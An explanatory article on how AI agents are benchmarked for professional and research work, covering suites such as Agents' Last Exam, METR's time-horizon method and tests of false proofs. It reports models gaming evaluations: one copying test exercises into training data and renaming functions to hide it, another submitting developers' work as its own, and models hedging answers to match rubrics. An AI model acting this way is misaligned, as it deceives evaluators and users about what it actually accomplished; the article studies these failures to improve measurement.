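In GDPval, OpenAI's suite of professional tasks, experts compare the model's work with a human professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. Experts invented these self-contained tasks for the test, and about 5% of them are now out of date. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model with web access can now look up.

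The Remote Labor Index, built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients on the platform Upwork. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Human judges decide whether the agent's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026.

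The agents' working conditions also improved over that period. Brand and Burnham note that the first runs were limited to one hour and lacked much of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 installed applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Better models probably still account for much of the rise. Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the builders extended the time limit and added software. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round as Fable 5, although its budget was $50 per project and Fable 5's was $150.

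Most of these projects involve 3D models, video, design or sound, so a low score isn't much evidence about how well a model analyses data. One finding that does bear on research is that agents did not fail more often on the projects that had taken the freelancers longer. Longer tasks were not necessarily harder in MirrorCode either, which is a problem for attempts to sum up a model's ability as the length of task it can finish.

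Agents' Last Exam has the widest range, with 1,490 tasks from 55 fields that include brain imaging, gene sequencing and materials science. A centre at UC Berkeley and the RDI Foundation lead the project, and the data company Snorkel AI contributes funding. Experts supplied projects they had already finished. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) runs each task on a virtual machine with separate folders for the input files, the agent's output and the reference answers. The agent can't open the folder of reference answers. It has at most five hours, and then a grading program collects its output. For about 93% of the publicly released kinds of task, this program uses fixed rules rather than a language model.

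In one manufacturing task, the agent writes cutting instructions for a milling machine. If the tool would collide with the part, the score is zero. Otherwise the grader compares the simulated part with the reference:

score = 0.70 × (share of surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of surface within 2 mm)

A part with 60% of its surface within 0.3 mm and 95% within 2 mm scores 0.42 + 0.285, or about 0.71. The agent's average score includes this partial credit, even though a machine shop would probably scrap the part. The part doesn't count as a pass, because a pass needs full credit.

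The difference between the two measures matters for the suite's best-known figures. Snorkel AI's launch post, *Agents' Last Exam*, reported that the best agent passed 26% of the tasks, and in September OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, also titled *Agents' Last Exam*, gives Astra a pass rate of 34.2%. The task set appears to be the same. The leaderboard lists 147 public tasks, but its pass rates fit the 152 that Sun and colleagues used. Astra's 34.2% is 52 out of 152, and no whole number out of 147 gives that percentage.

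But OpenAI's 59.3% is an average score that includes partial credit, while the 26% is a pass rate. In three months, the pass rate rose from 26% to 34.2%, and the average score rose from 45.8%, the best that Sun and colleagues found, to 59.3%. Both measures improved by about a third, whereas comparing 26% with 59.3% would suggest that agents' success had more than doubled.

The newer version of the suite has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports that Astra passes 42.6% of them and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%. Astra's pass rate rose eight points when the tasks changed, as much as the best pass rate had risen between June and September.

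Sun and colleagues also had language models sort the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. In 47% of the failed tasks, the agent followed a wrong plan or stopped too early. In 31% it lacked specialist knowledge or invented results, and in the other 22% its execution was faulty. If that pattern holds in research, scientists should spend more time checking the agent's plan than its code.

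### Scaffolds, loopholes and costs

GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but only 7.7% in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, barely above the untrained models' 7.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and in Claude Code. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later projects that raised PostTrainBench scores by adding structure to the agent's work, such as a shared memory of findings from earlier attempts.

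Sun and colleagues conclude that the model matters about three times as much as the scaffold. Pass rates differed by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold, but by only 4.9 points across five scaffolds with GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points across three with Claude Opus 4.7. However, the twelve models include some weak ones, and the best two in that scaffold, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, were only 0.6 points apart, so the scaffold mattered more than the choice between them. The scaffold figures also leave out GPT-5.4, for which the scaffold made a larger difference. It passed 20.5% of the tasks in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex, although Codex was the best scaffold for GPT-5.5. A researcher who adopts a model because of its score should therefore try to use the scaffold that produced the score.

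Agents also find ways to score without doing the work. PostTrainBench forbids training on the test questions, and a language model checks each run for violations. It flagged Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest score, in 12 of 84 runs. In one, the agent had copied test exercises into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, hiding the copying. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a working model and submitted the developers' finished version as its own. Flagged runs get the untrained model's score, so the published averages already include a penalty. However, the checker can miss violations or flag runs that followed the rules.

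The data company Mercor found a different loophole in APEX-Agents, its suite of banking, consulting and law tasks. Models were raising their scores by hedging so widely that some part of the answer matched the rubric. Mercor (2026) calls this "scattergunning" and has changed the grading so that noncommittal answers no longer earn credit. A lawyer who received such an answer would still have to work out which part was right.

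Automatic graders can overlook bad work even when nobody is exploiting them. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models. It was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when humans accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture should have shown was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90, so its scores could help someone choose between models but not decide whether to trust one with the work.

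These suites are expensive to run, which limits how often anyone repeats them. One attempt at one task in Agents' Last Exam costs $3 to $10 on average. The full MLS-Bench needs about 705 hours on an H100, or roughly $2,000 at the rental price that Rank and colleagues assume. On PostTrainBench, they could afford three runs per combination for the leading agents and one for many of the others. Even with three runs, results can be noisy. Opus 4.6 scored 75.9% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

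Spending more doesn't reliably produce better work either. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code cost $2,402 for an average score of 40.5%, while Composer 2.5, a cheaper model in the scaffold Cursor, scored 38.5% for $87. The two extra points may still be worth the money to a researcher whose time is expensive, but only if they come from tasks like hers.

### When the suites disagree

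SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, launched its own suite, GDPx, in November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that suites such as GDPval cover too many occupations where the best models will never be worth their price. GDPx instead covers eleven fields, including biology, materials science, chip design and AI research. SemiAnalysis made the suite's 206 tasks with 14 specialised data companies. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, at only 12%.

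Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra took first place with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). However, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra in Hong's test on Epoch AI's own office work.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Astra and Fable differ by 2.9 points, or about six of the 206 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample and each is scored as a pass or a fail, that difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points. The true standard error is probably somewhat lower, because both models attempted the same tasks, but the choice of tasks could easily account for the difference.

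Refusals also affect the ranking, because both companies' models sometimes decline tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment for safety reasons and get no credit for them. Kan and colleagues therefore publish another leaderboard without those fields and accept that either version could be called the correct one. Ignoring refusals makes sense when measuring ability, but a biologist has to count them, because a model that won't answer her question is no use to her however capable it is. Gemini 4 Carbon was the best model for biology in the launch results, probably because it refused less.

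Even a suite that covers many fields can be a poor guide to one of them. At the launch, Opus 5.5 led GDPx in chip design, hardware and trading, and GPT-6 Astra led in AI research and materials science. Nearly every model scored zero in law and finance, so the overall ranking would not help a lawyer choose a model.

Results for the same suite can also differ between testers. The tasks in Terminal-Bench Science come from researchers' own scientific work. OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, a lead of 12 points. Snorkel AI lists 68.1% and 40.0%, a lead of 28 points. The two may have used different versions of the suite or different settings. Both rank Astra first, but their results would give a laboratory very different ideas of how much it would gain by switching.

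When two suites rank models differently, it makes sense to look at which tasks produced the difference rather than average the rankings. Astra's lead in materials science is relevant to a materials scientist, and Fable's lead on Epoch AI's work is relevant to someone whose job is writing reports and checking data. Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on suites of paid work to become more useful in practice as well, but mainly for isolated tasks that a person has defined and will check.

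## Measuring models by the length of task they can finish

METR, the non-profit evaluator that built RE-Bench, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. This helps a researcher judge how large a job she can hand to a model, which she can't do from a pass rate on Agents' Last Exam or GDPx. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has shaped many forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the forecasting group AI Futures Project called the benchmark behind the chart the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

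The hours in a model's horizon measure how difficult the tasks are. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### How METR computes a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170. Of these, 66 take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, including fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The last seven are the eight-hour RE-Bench problems. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

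METR then times people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, mostly by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each task, they discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people succeed in two, four and eight hours, the length is (2 × 4 × 8)<sup>1/3</sup>, or four hours. The ordinary average would be 4.7 hours, because it gives the slowest person more weight. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

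Next, agents attempt the same tasks. METR now runs each agent six times per task, and reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the agent exploited the scoring program. METR scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the threshold for success at human level, so partial progress on a hard problem usually counts as failure.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

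P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI equation, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of *h* and β are those that best match the observed successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon.

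If a model has *h* = 16 hours and β = 0.6, a four-hour task is two doublings shorter than its horizon, so it succeeds with probability σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Solving σ(*x*) = 0.8 gives *x* = ln 4, or about 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is then 16 / 2<sup>2.31</sup>, or about 3.2 hours. This is a fifth of the 50% horizon, close to the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

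By the same formula, this model's 99% horizon is under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The curve also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

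Measuring models by task length depends on human completion time being a good guide to how hard a task is for agents. It was a good guide in Kwa and colleagues' data, where the logarithm of human time had a correlation of magnitude 0.91 with the average success rate across models. But task length did not predict failure on the Remote Labor Index or MirrorCode.

Range restriction, which also weakens comparisons between leading models, may explain part of the difference. METR's tasks run from one second to about 30 hours, nearly 17 doublings. If a set of jobs is only a fifth as spread out and the scatter stays the same, the earlier formula reduces a correlation of 0.91 to about 0.40. Task length is a good guide to whether an agent will do better on a question about file names or a day of programming, but a much weaker one when the comparison is between a ten-hour job and a twenty-hour job.

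### From one hour to 27

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in their study. Since 2019 the best horizon had doubled about every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. If that trend continued, the best horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated some older models' horizons, and the new tasks changed them considerably:

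| Model | Original horizon, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

METR's chart showed faster progress for the same models in February than in December because the task list had been revised. Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's on the original tasks and 89 times as long on the revised ones. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and most of the shifts were within the original margins of error.

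The new suite soon became too easy. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes almost every long task, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and its exact position depends on a handful of failures. Even for Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

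In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. Harder tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

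METR added longer tasks in its November update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original 212-day doubling time. The original trend would have put the best models at about eight hours by November. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

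### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Measuring a time horizon requires tasks that clearly succeed or fail, and much of research doesn't consist of such tasks. METR's November update therefore also includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. This is close to a researcher's job, because a good evaluation has to measure something that matters, and no program can confirm that it does. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

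Kinniment and colleagues report progress on the tasks that are hard to score, though the results are less impressive than those in coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, states that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also quotes METR's verdict that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design meets a minimum standard but nobody at METR would choose to run it. Models are much closer to meeting that standard than they were, but METR's researchers still have to design their own evaluations.

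Models performed worse than humans on the philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release partly on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Scores on such a test depend on whose ratings count as correct. A model could lose marks for missing a flaw, which is plainly a mistake, or for weighing a flaw differently from the raters, which may not be.

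METR had also noticed weak judgment earlier in the year. Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model METR tested had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. A researcher who had seen only the software results might have trusted it with such choices.

METR can't yet say how fast judgment is improving. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a number of doublings without a pass mark that different people apply in the same way. The 3.6-month figure may not apply to this half of the work.

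### Clean tasks and messy jobs

The most common complaint about the chart is that its tasks are unlike real work. METR largely accepts this, and warns that its self-contained, automatically scored tasks are much less messy than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference by listing 16 features that make work messy, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time, and giving each task one point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

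Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points, after adjusting for task length. That figure can't predict how agents would do on a research paper, because a paper lies outside the range of the tasks it was estimated from. But it suggests that an agent will do worse on a messy ten-hour job than the agent's time horizon implies.

METR replies that, from early 2023, success rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier and the cleaner half of tasks shorter than an hour. If that pattern holds, messiness delays when agents can do a given job but doesn't change how fast they improve. However, the evidence covers only short and moderately messy tasks, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

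Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is now large and growing. He compared horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal tasks. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's. Critics reply that the ECI may be a poor basis for the estimates and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

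Part of the gap may also come from whose hours each side counts. METR times people who are new to the project, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

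If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own researchers would take, familiarity alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18 out of Naam's 33. Messiness and the other differences would account for the remaining factor of roughly two to seven. This makes Naam's ratio a weaker criticism of METR's measurements. It doesn't help the researcher much, because she knows her own project and cares how long the work would take her.

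### A chart about software

METR's tasks mainly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields METR has found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A chemist therefore can't assume the 27-hour figure applies to chemistry, even for a well-defined problem with a checkable answer.

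Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. This fits METR's mixed results on judgment, though neither organisation has enough data to compare the two rates of progress directly.

### Uncertain human times

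METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the times for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lack valid human timings. Current models' horizons depend most on the long tasks, so they rely heavily on estimates of how long a person would take.

METR responds that it trusts the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. Doubling every human completion time would double every model's horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. A bias that affects only the long tasks is more serious because it changes the slope. Suppose unusually strong people did the long tasks, so METR recorded ten hours where an ordinary professional would take twenty. The newest models' horizons would then be half what they should be, while GPT-4's would be correct, and the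 trend would understate growth by one doubling.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were less stable. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test the bias from stronger people working on harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data.

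METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing log₂ *t* with a flexible curve that all the models share. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI.

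Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of human time don't always correspond to equal gains, so hours aren't reliably the equal units that Lewis found missing from other scales of AI ability, even though they look like them.

A flat stretch also makes the horizon less precise. At the 50% point, METR's curve falls by β/4 per doubling, or 15 percentage points if β is 0.6. A five-point error in the success rate then moves the horizon by a third of a doubling, about 26%. If success fell by only five points per doubling, the same error would double or halve the horizon. This mostly affects models from GPT-4's era. The best current models have horizons far beyond 30 minutes, where METR's straight line fits reasonably well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that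 horizons have grown exponentially.

### Choosing which jobs to delegate

METR's curve gives a success rate for each length of task, whereas GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is a success rate for one kind of question. A researcher can therefore use the curve to decide which jobs to delegate. By the earlier formula, delegating a job that takes *H* hours by hand saves *pH* − *c* hours on average, where *p* is the chance of success and *c* is the checking time in hours. If checking takes a fixed fraction *k* of *H*, the average saving is (*p* − *k*)*H*, so delegating saves time only when *p* is greater than *k*.

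The longest job worth delegating is therefore the one that the model completes with probability *k*. If checking takes half as long as doing the job, that is the 50% horizon. If it takes 80% as long, the 80% horizon is the limit. For the model with a 16-hour horizon and β = 0.6, the average savings are:

| Length of job by hand | Chance of success | Hours saved if checking takes a quarter of that time | Hours saved if checking takes half |
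|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 hours | 77% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 64 hours | 23% | −1.2 | −17.2 |

A researcher who can check a model's work quickly gains more from a 16-hour job that fails half the time than from a four-hour job that usually succeeds, but if checking is slow, she should keep to the shorter jobs. A GPQA Diamond score can't help her choose, because it doesn't measure how success changes as the work gets longer.

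The table assumes that her jobs resemble METR's tasks and that she works at the speed of METR's contractors. On a project she knows well, a job that takes her two hours might take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, if METR's experience with its own code is typical. The model's chance of success is then between 33% and 60%, rather than the 86% implied by its horizon for a two-hour task. If she spends half an hour checking the result, she saves between 10 and 42 minutes on average.

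## Tests of rigour in proofs, code and reports

A researcher who delegates a job saves *pH* − *c* hours, where *p* is the chance that the finished work is sound. METR's curve instead gives the chance that a scoring program accepts the work. When a program accepts unsound work, the researcher saves less time than the curve implies, or she misses the error and builds on it. Tests of rigour grade the argument, code or report itself, and most rely on expert readers.

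### Marking a proof

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, two judges independently mark each solution against a shared scheme that sets how many of the seven points each piece of progress earns. The solver who counted painted cubes by fitting a polynomial would lose most of the marks, while the one whose full argument ended in a multiplication error would keep nearly all of them.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models, starting within hours of the release of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. Eleven reasoning models attempted each of the six problems four times. The contest organisers publish no marking scheme, so the researchers wrote one and practised on three problems from the year before. Four judges with olympiad experience marked the attempts, with two judges for each problem.

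The best model, a revised DeepSeek-R1, scored 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and together they produced one perfect solution in 168 attempts. In contests that ask only for a final number, leading models were already doing about as well as the top human entrants.

Some errors came from habits that do no harm when only the final answer is graded. Models often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general. A pattern that holds in small cases can still fail later. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it equals 41². One model correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a condition, then gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a model for putting one answer in a box. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human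 contestants usually know when they haven't.

These scores were out of date within about a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that keeps testing new models on mathematics, and reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. An open model in a specialised scaffold scored 86% on the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, which would have placed it among the top three human entrants. The contest's official jury marked the proofs. MathArena's builders warn that contests this small are not reliable for comparing models, though they can be used to track the field's progress.

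### Research proofs and their referees

Olympiad problems are designed to have short solutions, but *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. Each had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds built by university teams. In June, 30 experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs, two or three to a proof, without knowing which system had written each one.

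The referees could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. When some asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the organisers told them to consider whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to repair the gap without anyone reviewing the repair. This is close to what a researcher needs to know, since both kinds of revision require a repair, but a major one also requires another round of checking.

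For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. One system solved a problem about random processes with a different approach from the human proof, which impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author two weeks of part-time work.

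The AI proofs tended to cover routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. One proof relied on a lemma attributed to published work, but the referees couldn't find the lemma in the cited source and constructed a counterexample to it. A reader who checks a few random steps of such a proof will mostly see the detailed, routine ones. She has to find the step on which everything depends, which takes nearly as much expertise as writing the proof.

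A proof could also pass the referees without being publishable, because the organisers had asked them to give any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by the problem's own author. Two of them never cited it, and one reused its terminology and the labels in its argument. The organisers said a journal would probably have rejected that proof at once. A researcher could still use the mathematics, but would have to find its source before publishing it.

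ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117, while the scaffold from the University of California, Los Angeles, which used the same model, cost about $4,800. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a scaffold can improve the quality of the mathematics, but at a substantial price. All of these systems predate GPT-6 Astra, so current systems would probably do better.

### False statements to prove

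A contest problem that asks for a proof tells the solver that the statement is true, but researchers have no such assurance. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed one of the First Proof problems, recalls that he and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove a property of a new mathematical object, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. An assistant that gave them a convincing but flawed proof during those hours would have done them harm.

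Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested for this with 504 false statements. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions. A language model used each problem's solution to make the statement false but plausible, and an olympiad medallist refined the results and discarded the weak ones. In one original problem, the task is to find every function on a set of very large integers that satisfies *f*(*xy* + *c*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). In the altered version, it is to show that a nonzero function does so, although none exists.

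GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested but still "proved" 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 21.5% of those whose true version it could solve and 47.7% of those it couldn't. A model is therefore more likely to mislead researchers on harder problems, where they most need help.

MathArena's BrokenArXiv applies the same idea to research. It takes results from the abstracts of new papers and turns them into statements that must be false if the paper is right, for example by reversing an implication. A model passes if it identifies the error or reports that it can't find a proof. In the May 2026 results, GPT-5.5 passed on 72% of the 87 statements, GPT-5.4 on 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%.

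### How much a claimed proof is worth

Suppose that a model soundly proves 90% of the true claims a researcher gives it and "proves" 30% of the false ones. If she gives it 100 claims and half are true, she gets back 45 sound proofs and 15 bogus ones, so 75% of the proofs are sound. If only a fifth of her claims are true, she gets 18 sound proofs and 24 bogus ones, and the sound share falls to 43%. In general, with *q* for the share of her claims that are true, *t* for the share of true claims the model proves and *f* for the share of false claims it "proves",

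sound share = *tq* / (*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Early in a project, when most guesses are wrong, *q* may well be a fifth or lower. Making the model better at proving true theorems (*t*), which is all an olympiad score measures, then hardly helps. If *q* is a fifth, raising *t* from 90% to 100% increases the sound share only from 43% to 45%. Lowering *f* from 30% to 15% instead increases it to 60%. For 95% of the proofs to be sound, *f* would have to be below about 1.2%.

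The next table uses the BrokenArXiv results for *f* and assumes that every model proves 90% of true claims, which flatters the weaker ones.

| Model | False claims "proved" | Sound share if half the claims are true | Sound share if a fifth are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 76% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 59% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 52% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 49% | 19% |

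On these assumptions, a proof from Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost no evidence of whether the researcher's claim is true. A proof from Claude Opus 4.6 makes the claim very slightly less likely to be true, because the model is a little more likely to offer a proof when a claim is false than when it is true.

Models may do better than this in real use. These tests use statements chosen to look plausible, and the prompt asks for a proof. A researcher can instead ask the model to prove or disprove her claim, which doesn't suggest an answer. Petrov and colleagues tried changes to the prompt and extra training on BrokenMath, and both substantially reduced the rate of false proofs but didn't eliminate them. Newer models may also have improved, as GPT-5.5 did on GPT-5.4. Even so, GPT-5.5's rate of false proofs would have to fall by a factor of more than 20 before a researcher whose claims are mostly false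 could trust its proofs without checking them.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean can bring *f* close to zero. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by permitted rules. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how long it is. The researcher only has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. No other quick check would have been practical for a proof as long as Alpöge's.

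The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to state in Lean that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. She writes that for every number *N* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *N*, with *p* − *q* ≤ 2. If she declares *p* and *q* as natural numbers, subtraction in Lean never goes below zero, so 11 − 101 equals 0. Any two different primes then satisfy the condition if the smaller one comes first. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of her statement, but the twin prime conjecture would remain unproved.

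Slips like this are a bigger problem on hard questions, because a model can often prove the faulty statement but not the correct one. Suppose 5% of formal statements contain a slip that makes them easy, and a model proves 90% of these but only 17% of the correct statements. From 1,000 statements, Lean would accept 45 proofs of faulty statements and about 162 of correct ones, so 22% of the accepted proofs would be worthless. If the model could also prove 90% of the correct statements, the figure would be only 5%.

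The 17% in this example is GPT-5.5's real score on ArXivLean, MathArena's set of 41 formal statements taken from new papers. A language model translates each result into Lean, and a human expert checks the translation. A program called Comparator catches proofs that use quirks of Lean's syntax to change what the statement means. GPT-5.5 answered 74% of MathArena's research questions that have a definite final answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* attributes the low ArXivLean score partly to the fact that one problem may need thousands of lines of Lean about mathematics that nobody has formalised before.

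In May 2026, a mathematician with an ordinary research question and a modest budget could rarely get a Lean proof from a model. The Riemann proof shows that much more is possible with months of work and expert guidance. Lean does little for a chemist whose conclusions depend on measurements, because no proof can confirm that the instrument was working.

### Code that passes its tests

For code, automatic tests replace the answer key. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared them with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmer's tests, which it had not seen, 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its proposed code changes and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

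Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. One got the core of the task wrong in a way that the original programmer's tests had missed.

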